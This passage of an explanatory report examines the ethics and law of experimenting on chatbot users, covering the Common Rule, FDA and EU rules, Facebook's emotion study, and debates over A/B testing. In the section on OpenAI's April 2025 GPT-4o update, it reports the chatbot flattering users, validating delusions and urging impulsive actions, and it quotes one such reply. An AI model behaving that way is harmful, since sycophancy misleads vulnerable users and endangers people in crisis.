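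The team should also keep following people who stop using the chatbot. In the Daejeon trial, an athlete must stop the sessions after a confirmed level 3 alert, a psychiatric admission or a decision by the psychiatrist that continuing is unsafe. Unless they withdraw consent, athletes who stop can still answer questionnaires, and their data stay in the main analysis. Dropping these athletes would remove the worst outcomes from the results.

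Even with these precautions, a trial measures the combined effect of a chatbot and the staff who monitor its users. This can exaggerate the benefit of a therapy chatbot. Therabot's users with depression had 51 percent fewer symptoms on average, but staff also stepped in when something went wrong. The same chatbot sold without such staff might not produce the same result. Researchers should therefore report how often they intervened in each arm, and why, alongside the main findings.

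## What companies may test on their users without ethics review

US federal law requires almost none of these precautions when a company compares two versions of a chatbot on its own users, partly because of who pays for the experiment and partly because of how the Common Rule defines research.

### Which research the Common Rule covers

Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the rule covers a study only if the research itself has a link to the federal government. An experiment that a company pays for itself is therefore normally outside the rule, even if the company also sells software to the government.

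An activity also counts as research only if it was designed "to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which roughly means knowledge useful beyond the case at hand. A company that wants to know whether version B of its chatbot keeps more users than version A is asking only about its own products. If it wants to know whether flattery makes people dependent on chatbots, the answer would matter to every chatbot maker. The same experiment can answer both questions, so the classification depends on why the company ran it.

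Hospitals have a similar problem when they try to improve their care. In nonbinding guidance, HHS says most of these efforts aren't research. For example, a hospital isn't doing research when it adopts a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and checks patients' charts to see whether errors fell. But if it introduces an untested treatment partly to gather scientific evidence about it, the project may be research. Whether the hospital plans to publish doesn't settle the matter, because people publish accounts of many things that aren't research, and a project can be research even if nobody plans to publish it.

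By that reasoning, a company can't turn research into product testing by keeping the results secret. A test of an untried chatbot personality also looks more like the untested treatment than the prescription procedure. But the question rarely comes up, because the Common Rule wouldn't apply without a federal link.

### When universities promise more than the rule requires

An institution that does federally supported research on people must promise in writing to follow the Common Rule, unless the research is exempt. For years, US institutions could tick a box to extend that promise to all their nonexempt research on people, whoever funded it. HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) could then investigate studies that HHS did not fund, as Kelly (2024) explains in *The Implications of “checking the box” on Your Federalwide Assurance*.

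HHS removed that option from the form in March 2026, according to OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement*. Universities can keep the same standard as their own policy, but OHRP will not oversee the additional research. If a charity or an AI company pays for a professor's chatbot trial, the professor now usually goes to an IRB because the university requires it, not because federal law does.

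### Medical products and companions

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules that depend on the product rather than on who funds the research. Its consent regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations cover clinical investigations that support an application to market a drug, medical device or other product the agency regulates. A company that wants to sell an AI therapist as a medical device would normally need an IRB's approval and participants' consent for its trials, even if it funded the trials itself.

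Whether a chatbot is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The law firm Sidley reports in *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) that the agency acknowledged at that meeting that some general wellness products fall outside its oversight. The FDA issued new guidance on wellness products in 2026, but another law firm, Arnall Golden Gregory, warns in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* that marketing claims can still turn a product into a regulated device.

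Companies therefore have a reason to avoid medical language. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) reports that many developers present their chatbots as wellness, lifestyle or companionship tools to escape medical device rules. The research institute also found that people regularly use chatbots for mental health support whatever the label. A company that sells a "companion" probably doesn't trigger the FDA's consent rules by testing whether a warmer tone brings depressed users back more often.

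### Maryland's exception

Maryland is the clearest exception to the funding rule. Its statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General*, requires all research using human subjects to follow the federal regulations. The law took effect in October 2002. According to the Maryland Attorney General, it lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful research and requires IRBs to show their minutes, with confidential parts removed, to anyone who asks.

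The law still leaves out many product tests. It uses the federal definition of research (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001*), so a company can argue that its A/B test was not meant to produce generalizable knowledge. According to a letter from the Maryland Attorney General (2002), the federal exemptions also still apply, although an institution needs a reasonable process for deciding which studies qualify. It is also unclear whether a California company is conducting research in Maryland when one of its users lives in Baltimore.

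The table applies these rules to some typical chatbot studies.

| Study | Ethics review required by law |
|---|---|
| A university trial of a flattering chatbot, on a federal grant | IRB review under the Common Rule, unless the study is exempt |
| The same trial, paid for by a charity | None under the Common Rule, though the university's own policy usually requires it |
| A company's A/B test to choose the version users prefer | None under the Common Rule |
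| A company's self-funded trial of whether chatbots cause loneliness | None under the Common Rule; IRB review in Maryland, unless exempt |
| A company's trial to get an AI therapist approved as a medical device | Normally IRB review under FDA rules |

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute over these gaps began with a 2014 paper by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* describes how Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012 to test whether people's moods spread to their friends through what they post.

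Software classified a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each time a user viewed the feed, each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

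People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own, but only by about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. Their use of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When Facebook hid negative posts instead, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the effect on social satisfaction in the three-week flattery trial.

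Even that may overstate what happened to people's moods. Someone whose friends sound gloomy may write less cheerfully out of tact, and software that counts words will score "not happy" as positive. Kramer and his coauthors argued that tiny effects still matter on a network of Facebook's size, because they could change hundreds of thousands of posts a day.

The two academics had helped design the experiment, but Cornell University's IRB did not review it. The IRB concluded that Hancock, then a professor at Cornell, was not directly engaged in research on human subjects, because Facebook had run the experiment and he had seen only the results, without any data on identifiable people. Under this approach, a professor can help plan an experiment on hundreds of thousands of people and avoid review by leaving the company to run it.

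Cornell's press release first named the Army Research Office as a funder of the study. Army funding could have brought the study under the Common Rule, but the university later corrected the release to say that the study had no outside funding.

In the paper, the researchers treated users' agreement to Facebook's data policy as informed consent. But Forbes reported that the policy did not mention research until four months after the experiment. Even if it had done so earlier, a general clause that few users read would not have told anyone about an attempt to alter their mood.

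The journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern in July 2014 but did not retract the paper. Its editor accepted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

Later that month, the dating site OkCupid revealed an experiment of its own. The site had told some pairs of users that they were 90 percent matches when its algorithm rated them at 30 percent, to see whether they would talk more. It told them the correct figure afterwards, so they received more debriefing than Facebook's users did. Two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, asked Maryland's attorney general to act against both companies under the state's research law, but no enforcement case is known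 to have followed.

Facebook responded to the criticism by setting up an internal process for reviewing sensitive research. Other companies also review some studies voluntarily. Google DeepMind's trial of personalized relationship advice went to an internal ethics board, and an IRB approved the MIT trial that OpenAI helped run. Voluntary review can improve a study, but the company decides which experiments go through it and can ignore or abolish it. Companies seem more likely to use it for studies they plan to publish than for routine tests of a new version.

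### How OpenAI tested a more flattering ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. The company published an unusually full account of its testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users often prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

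A new version then went through several kinds of checks:

1. Automated tests measured such things as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
2. Experienced staff talked to the model and judged how it felt to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
3. Safety tests looked mainly for help given to malicious users, and for bad answers about subjects such as suicide and health.
4. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

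The automated tests looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The testers' impressions were the only reason to hold back the update, and the company released it because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call".

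The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up and then checked whether users gave it one. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on such a test, whether or not its advice was good.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a less favorable account from a November 2025 *New York Times* investigation. According to the *Times*, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers approved it to prioritize engagement.

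In both accounts, testers had doubts, but the results from users outweighed them. The accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. If the *Times* is right, managers knew what was wrong before the release. Internal messages could settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

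### From a small test to everyone

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

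The company admitted that the update had flattered people, validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I’m proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

Only the A/B test was an experiment in the sense used here. It had a comparison group and reached a small share of users, while the release gave everyone the same version. An ethics board that reviewed the A/B test might have asked for a measure of harm, but it would have had no authority over the release. Banning the test wouldn't have protected users either, because OpenAI could have released the update without it.

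A test on that scale could have detected harms that university trials miss. Suppose OpenAI had included 0.1 percent of its weekly users, or 500,000 people, and divided them equally between the old and new versions. If 0.15 percent of them show signs of suicidal planning in a week, as OpenAI later estimated, the old version would have about 375 cases. A version that raised the rate by a quarter would have about 469, giving

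*z* = (469 − 375) / √(469 + 375) ≈ 3.2

This would cross the threshold of 3 within a week, whereas a trial with 1,000 people per arm would probably miss even a doubling over four weeks. The calculation assumes that these conversations could be detected equally well in both versions by OpenAI, which had not yet published its detection method. But the main weakness of the April test was probably what it measured, not how many people took part.

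OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would block a release over problems with deception, personality or other behavior, even when A/B tests looked good, and would give more weight to its testers' judgment. In some cases it planned to let users volunteer to try a version before release, the only one of these changes that resembles asking for consent. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them. It also asked how OpenAI had informed the users who received the harmful replies.

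The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. According to The Decoder, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and the company aimed to raise its daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

Nobody has established how much harm the update caused. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. But these cases were not limited to the days of the update. One of the three, the teenager Adam Raine, died on April 11, about two weeks before the release. The older version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so people were exposed to flattery before and after the update too.

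### What US law does require

US law limits how companies can experiment on users, but most of it is enforced after the fact. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Users can hardly avoid a test they don't know about, but the FTC would have more trouble proving that a particular version of a chatbot injured them, especially if the company never measured harm.

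In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC could discover a harmful experiment through such an investigation, but companies don't need its permission to experiment on their users.

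State legislatures have been more active. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026, and 16 states with new laws by the end of July. Most of this legislation is meant to reduce emotional harms such as dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. Virginia's two bills did not pass, and legislators sent them to the commission for study.

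New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol and adds protections for minors, such as reminders at least every three hours to take a break. These laws apply to every version that a company tests on users in the state. A company couldn't remove the crisis protocol from one arm of a trial, but it could still randomly assign adults to a friendlier or more flattering version without asking them.

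JCOTS also found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting, and it recommended that Virginia require companies to be more open. Outsiders often learn about company experiments only through leaks or lawsuits. For example, court papers unsealed in November 2025 described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the filing, people who stayed away for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta ended the project without publishing the result. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed, but outsiders cannot judge that claim without seeing the study.

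### What European law adds

The European Union does not generally require companies to get ethics approval for product tests, but two of its laws restrict those tests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have one of six legal bases for using personal data. Consent is one, but a company may instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in improving its product, provided that users' rights don't outweigh that interest. It needs a stronger justification, such as explicit consent, to use information about health or sexual orientation, which people often confide to a chatbot. If its use of data is likely to pose a high risk to people, the company must assess that risk in writing beforehand.

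In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million under the GDPR, partly because it had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and had no way of checking their ages. But the GDPR mainly governs what a company does with data, so a company could handle every conversation lawfully and still test how much flattery keeps people talking.

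Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. This ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

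Both bans apply to chatbots already on the market, including versions that only some users receive in an A/B test. The Act covers systems that cause the distortion even if the company did not intend it. Applying the ban to ordinary flattery would still be hard. A regulator would have to show that the flattery was a manipulative or deceptive technique and was likely to cause significant harm, and the average effects in the trials so far have been small.

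The Act also has consent rules for testing AI in real-world conditions, which look much more like research ethics. Participants must generally give informed consent and be free to leave at any time. A public authority must approve the testing plan, though in some cases the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond. A test may normally last up to six months and be extended once for another six. But the rules cover only tests of certain high-risk systems before they go on the market, such as AI for hiring, education, credit or policing.

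A general chatbot or companion isn't on that list merely because people confide in it. A voice companion could qualify if it inferred users' emotions from the sound of their voices, because the list includes emotion recognition based on biometric data. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for the listed systems to December 2027 at the latest. The date makes little difference for most companion chatbots, because the consent rules wouldn't cover them.

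The Act may not apply to university researchers at all, because it exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. For a trial, a European team could therefore build a manipulative chatbot that no company could lawfully offer to the public. The team would still have to follow data protection law and any national or university rules on ethics review.

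## Whether the same experiment needs the same safeguards whoever runs it

Suppose a professor and a chatbot company each assign adults at random to a flattering or an ordinary version of the same chatbot for four weeks. The professor needs an IRB's approval and usually the participants' consent. The company can start the same afternoon without telling anyone. The argument against treating them differently has two premises and a conclusion:

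1. Research safeguards exist to protect people from the risks of taking part.
2. A chatbot poses the same risk to a person whoever assigns that person to it.
3. Therefore, the company's users are due the same safeguards as the professor's participants.

Schroeder (2016) similarly argued from Facebook's experiment on emotions that it is no longer feasible to let private companies set their own standards.

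The first premise is true but incomplete, because consent also respects people's right to decide for themselves, even when the risk is tiny. That right strengthens users' claim to be asked for consent. Governments may attach conditions to research they pay for, which helps explain why regulation began with federally funded studies, but not why people in other studies should get less protection.

The second premise needs more care. A company's users have already chosen its chatbot, so a small change may add little to their risk, while a professor may introduce a companion chatbot to people who have never used one. But companies test on far more people. If flattery seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a university trial with 500 people in the flattering arm would probably harm nobody, while a company test with 250,000 would harm about 25. The company therefore has more reason to watch for harm,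 even though each person's risk is the same.

Both groups therefore deserve equally good protection, but not necessarily identical paperwork. A company that already scans conversations for suicidal language could monitor a test with that software, while a professor might have to hire clinicians. The argument also leaves open which side should change, since giving the professor's participants as little protection as the company's users would also make the treatment equal.

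### The companies' replies

Companies can say that users agreed to experiments by accepting the terms of service. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You*, Facebook users consent to research when they sign up. But people who accept a clause covering every future test don't know that next month's chatbot will flatter them more, so they can't weigh that risk.

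The DETOUR Act, a bill proposed in the US Congress, would reject this kind of consent. *The DETOUR Act* (2019), an analysis of the first version by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that companies would have to describe an experiment's benefits, risks and consequences in full. Agreeing to general terms of service wouldn't count as informed consent, and children under 13 couldn't give it at all.

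The terms-of-service reply sounds more plausible for trivial tests, but only because those tests are nearly harmless. A company can test a new font without specific consent, whatever its terms of service say, and users asked to approve every new font would soon click "yes" without reading.

Companies can also point out that users may leave at any time, but so may participants in university trials, and IRBs still require other protections. Few users will notice that their chatbot has become slightly more agreeable, and those who enjoy the flattery have no obvious reason to leave. A companion chatbot can also make leaving harder. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became sadder about the conversations ending as the month went on.

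Another reply is that a company wants a better product, not scientific knowledge. That difference helps decide whether US regulations count a test as research, but it doesn't change what the chatbot does to a lonely user. It may affect what participants gain, because a company's users get the improved product, while a professor's participants may get only a fee. Doctors can likewise adjust a patient's treatment without asking an IRB because they are trying to help that patient.

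But what is better for the company isn't always better for its users. Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, gives the example of banks that used software to time the processing of customers' transactions so as to maximize overdraft fees. Chatbot companies may similarly gain from keeping people talking longer than is good for them. They can claim the doctor's excuse only for tests meant to benefit users.

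The threat of lawsuits and fines probably already makes companies careful, but courts and regulators usually act after someone has been hurt, and injured users may never learn that there was a test. Liability can also discourage a company from measuring harm, because the results could become evidence against it. IRBs still review universities' studies, even though people can sue universities too.

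The best of these replies is that review would delay safety fixes. If a chatbot starts encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves, nobody should have to wait for a committee before correcting it. The Common Rule already lets researchers change an approved study without waiting for the IRB when the change is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants. Companies could have the same exception, with a review afterwards.

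The exception should cover withdrawing a dangerous version or blocking a dangerous reply, but not every change that a company describes as a safety improvement. A new way of responding to distressed people, for example, might make them feel rejected, so the company should test it carefully before giving it to everyone.

### The A/B illusion

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer raises a more serious challenge in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). She describes what she calls the A/B illusion, in which people object when an organization tests two versions of something, even though they would accept either version if the organization gave it to everyone untested.

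The education company Pearson randomly assigned schools to different versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and another showed none. The test drew public criticism, although nobody seems to have objected to the earlier software, which had no such messages. Students without the messages attempted more problems, so Pearson might have made its product worse if it had followed its instincts and shown them to everyone.

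If a company may give all its users version A or all of them version B, then testing each version on half of them exposes no one to anything the company couldn't have given them anyway. Users don't consent in any of these cases, but after a test the company knows which version works better. A law that required review of tests but not of launches would therefore burden only the companies that check whether their ideas work.

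### Do people really object to experiments?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. One group read that he had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, another that he put them on posters, and a third that he would assign patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

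Each person rated the director's decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average was 3.93 for the badges and 4.35 for the posters, but only 2.74 for the experiment. The team then tried seven scenarios outside the hospital, such as retirement plans and self-driving cars. People rated the experiment lower in six of them, by 0.44 standard deviations on average. Health workers objected to experiments in the medical scenarios about as strongly as the public did.

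None of the scenarios mentioned consent. The team analyzed written comments from four studies. Among people who read about an experiment, 18 percent complained that nobody had asked or told those affected. Fewer than 1 percent of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked the people affected by that policy either.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and another 30 percent can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30 percent. An experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60 percent, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. In Meyer and colleagues' retirement scenario, 19 percent objected to each plan and 37 percent to the experiment, which is about what this explanation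 predicts.

Dietvorst and colleagues reanalyzed seven of the scenarios and found an average rating of 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for each person's less-favored policy. However, they had to estimate the second figure by pairing ratings from different people, because each original participant had rated only one option. Dietvorst and colleagues also argued that the hospital scenario was unfair, because only people who read about the experiment learned that the director could have used both reminders and had chosen not to.

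Meyer's team answered with five new studies of 1,955 people in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020). This time everyone rated both policies and the experiment. In four of the five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. In the retirement scenario, 42 percent rated it below both plans. Adding up people's objections to each plan can't explain that result. Across the five studies, though, 37 percent ranked the experiment as the best option and 44 percent as the worst.

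According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Nina Mazar and two of the university's researchers found an aversion to experiments when they repeated one of the original studies exactly, but no general aversion in six studies with different wording, more ways to answer or participants from more countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the team had changed too many things at once to show which of them mattered. They also noted that some of the team's measures did show an aversion.

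What people call moral may also differ from what they would choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked people in Germany about a program that helps poor households replace old refrigerators. When asked for the most moral way to choose between two methods of reaching those households, 39 percent said an experiment. But when 500 other people made a choice that could take effect for 200 real households, 72 percent chose the experiment, as did 67 percent of 75 policymakers and practitioners.

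That finding may overstate support for experiments in general, because participants could later earn money by predicting which method worked better, and the experiment would help them predict. The stakes were also low. None of these studies covered a chatbot that might harm its users.

The aversion therefore seems real in some settings but depends on the wording and the stakes. A company shouldn't assume that people who complain about its experiment are confused, because they may dislike one of the versions. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that the Facebook and OkCupid experiments included things people would object to even outside an experiment, such as giving users false information about a match.

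However, Meyer's argument doesn't depend on how common the illusion is. Even if nobody had it, it would still be strange to restrict a company's tests while letting the company impose the same changes on everyone.

### When one version may be harmful

Meyer and colleagues limit their claim to cases in which neither version is objectionable or clearly better than the other. They also accept that people can reasonably insist on consenting to an untested policy. Their claim doesn't cover a company that suspects its new chatbot makes people dependent, because giving that chatbot to everyone would also be wrong.

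A test would give the suspect version to fewer people than a full launch, but that doesn't justify the test, because the company can also choose to do neither. In the same way, a restaurant that suspects its oysters are bad can't defend serving them to half its customers by saying that it could have served them to everyone.

A harmful-exposure trial doesn't fit Meyer's conditions whether a professor or a company runs it, so it needs the separate justification discussed earlier. A law should require review based on facts an outsider can check, such as which behavior the company is changing and whether teenagers will use the new version. If the law required review only when a company suspected harm, staff would have a reason not to look for problems or write them down.

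The A/B illusion argument is also weaker if a company measures only whether users like the new version. The hospital director in Meyer and colleagues' study planned to compare how many patients survived. If he had asked only whether doctors preferred badges or posters, the experiment wouldn't have shown which reminder saved more lives.

With flattery, a test that counts thumbs-up ratings can be worse than no test. A company that tossed a coin to choose between a flattering chatbot and a more candid one would release the candid one half the time. If it used the ratings, it would probably release the flattering one almost every time, because people enjoy flattery, and it would be more confident in that wrong decision.

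Meyer's argument therefore supports testing new versions, but only with measures that could reveal a problem. For a warmer chatbot, these might include sleep loss and reduced contact with friends as well as user ratings. The argument also gives lawmakers a reason to apply the same rules to launches as to tests, so that a company can't avoid review by skipping the test.

### Is every launch an experiment?

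Linnet Taylor goes further in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, arguing that AI companies are experimenting on all of society and that regulators should widen the definition of experimentation to include digital and data-driven testing. Software companies now release unfinished products and watch what people do with them. Taylor also describes trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people may have little choice about taking part.

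Her proposal would treat tests and launches alike. She also recognizes that an experiment can affect people outside any identifiable group of participants. When students use chatbots to cheat, for example, they harm teachers and classmates who never agreed to take part.

But if every software release counted as an experiment, ethics boards would have to review bug fixes and font changes. A launch also lacks the comparison group of a randomized test, so it is hard to tell what the launch caused. Lawmakers could achieve much of what Taylor wants without changing the definition by requiring review of any change that could seriously harm people, whatever the company calls it.

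### Review inside the company

Calo opposed making companies follow the full IRB rules, because they need to work quickly and protect trade secrets. He proposed that a government agency or the industry commission a set of ethical principles for studying consumers, like those the Belmont Report set out for research. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then set up a consumer subject review board, a small committee of employees with different kinds of training.

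The committee would quickly approve projects that were clearly meant to help consumers. It would look harder at others, such as a study of how long moviegoers will sit through commercials before demanding a refund. Calo suggested that the FTC might give some legal protection to companies with sufficiently strong and open committees. He admitted that companies would find ways to game the system.

Such a committee would take little more than its members' time, but the legal protection could harm users if a weak committee's approval made it harder for the FTC to act. The FTC should therefore offer this protection only to companies whose committees include outsiders and publish their decisions.

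Facebook later built a similar review process. According to Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, every proposal first went to a research lead, an expert in the subject with training in ethics. The lead could quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as changing a button's size or color. Studies of deeply personal topics or of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, went to five experts. These studies could begin only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that the company had dealt with the possible harms.

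Requiring all five to agree is stricter than an IRB's majority vote, but the five were Facebook employees. At a meeting on the ethics of big data research, the education professor Rey Junco said, "You need someone on that review board who can't get fired," according to MIT Technology Review. Jackman doesn't say how often the group rejected a study, so it is hard to know whether it ever stopped one the company badly wanted.

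Facebook's rules for which studies needed closer review would also miss some risky chatbot tests. A small increase in flattery for all users isn't aimed at a particular group or a personal topic, so a research lead could treat it as an ordinary product improvement. Chatbot companies should also require closer review of any change in how their chatbots influence people.

### Outside boards and public registers

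An outside board would be more independent. Independent IRBs already review many industry trials of medical treatments, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that they become faster and more consistent by seeing hundreds of similar studies. A board that specialized in chatbots might likewise learn which safeguards work. Companies would have to pay for the review, wait for it, and show their plans to outsiders. They might also choose the most lenient board, and a board that depends on their fees has a reason to please them. A regulator could prevent this by assigning each study to an accredited board and collecting the fee itself.

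Outside review makes sense for the few tests that could cause serious or lasting harm. Sending every test to an outside board would be a mistake, because large companies test many minor changes, such as button colors, and reviewing hundreds of these would leave board members less time for the tests that could hurt someone.

The DETOUR Act was much broader. According to Senator John Thune (2021), one of its sponsors, it would have required informed consent before a large online company divided its users into groups for behavioral experiments. A House version posted by Bill Sponsor would have required a review board with the power to reject any behavioral experiment, but the companies would have set up these "independent" boards themselves. American Action Forum's *DETOUR Act Gives Sweeping Powers to FTC* objected that the bill would massively extend the FTC's authority. None of the versions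 introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2023 became law.

The bill's disclosure requirements are worth keeping. The 2021 text published by the U.S. Congress would have required companies to tell affected users the general purpose of their behavioral experiments at least every 90 days, and to tell the public about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. Because users could learn of a test after it had begun, disclosure would be less likely to spoil the results.

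A public register would cost less than outside review. Companies would worry about showing their plans to competitors, but they could wait a few months before publishing details of low-risk tests. For riskier tests, they should also report what they measured and found, so that outsiders could see whether a company that claims to care about dependence ever checks for it. But a register can't protect people during a test, so it can only supplement review.

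### Lighter review for academics

Equal treatment could also mean making review easier for university researchers when the risk is low. Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining IRB Review of AI Human Subjects Research (AIHSR)*, propose a three-stage framework that matches the review to how developed an AI system is and how much it could affect people. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for IRBs, uses stages that Eto and two colleagues had proposed earlier:

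- In **Discovery**, researchers gather data and explore what the AI might do. The IRB looks mainly at where the data came from and whether it could identify anyone.
- In **Translation**, researchers test how well and how reliably the AI works and look for risks.
- In **Deployment**, they use it in real conditions.

This could save time in medical research, where a team may spend years developing an AI system before it affects a patient. It would help less with a trial of a commercial companion chatbot, because the chatbot is already in use. A finished chatbot may still be unsafe, so an IRB needs to know what it will do to participants as well as how far along its development is.

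An IRB could adapt the idea by dividing a study into stages by how much exposure people get. It could approve tests on simulated users, then a single chat with 50 adults, then a four-week trial, and set in advance the conditions for moving to the next stage. The researchers would prepare one application instead of three, and the board would spend most of its time on the four-week trial. The main danger is that a small first group could show no harm by chance, which might make the board too relaxed about the larger trial.

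The Institute for Progress also wants academics to be free to choose among accredited IRBs. University policies typically require them to use their own university's board. Letting them choose could speed up reviews, but researchers, like companies, might look for the most lenient board. To prevent this, a new board should see any earlier refusal and the reasons for it.

### A threshold based on risk

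These ideas could fit into one system for universities and companies. The level of review would depend on the worst harm that an informed outsider could reasonably expect, and on who would be exposed to it:

| Level | Which changes it covers | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Changes that are very unlikely to cause more than brief annoyance | Keep a record of the change |
| Quick review | Small changes in how a chatbot treats adults who already use it, if any likely harm is mild and reversible | Get approval from a trained reviewer outside the team; measure harm as well as satisfaction; set a stopping rule; tell people that tests take place and let them opt out; publish the results |
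| Outside review | Changes that could cause serious or lasting harm, make a chatbot much more manipulative or personal, or increase a suspected hazard for minors or people in crisis | Get approval from an independent board and specific consent from participants; arrange safety monitoring, an escalation protocol and debriefing |

A similar distinction appears in *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, which covers methods for testing health messages. It describes the risk of A/B tests as usually minimal, but recommends more care when the topic is sensitive or the test might be deceptive or manipulative. In those cases, it suggests using a website the researchers control, so that they can ask for consent or debrief people afterwards.

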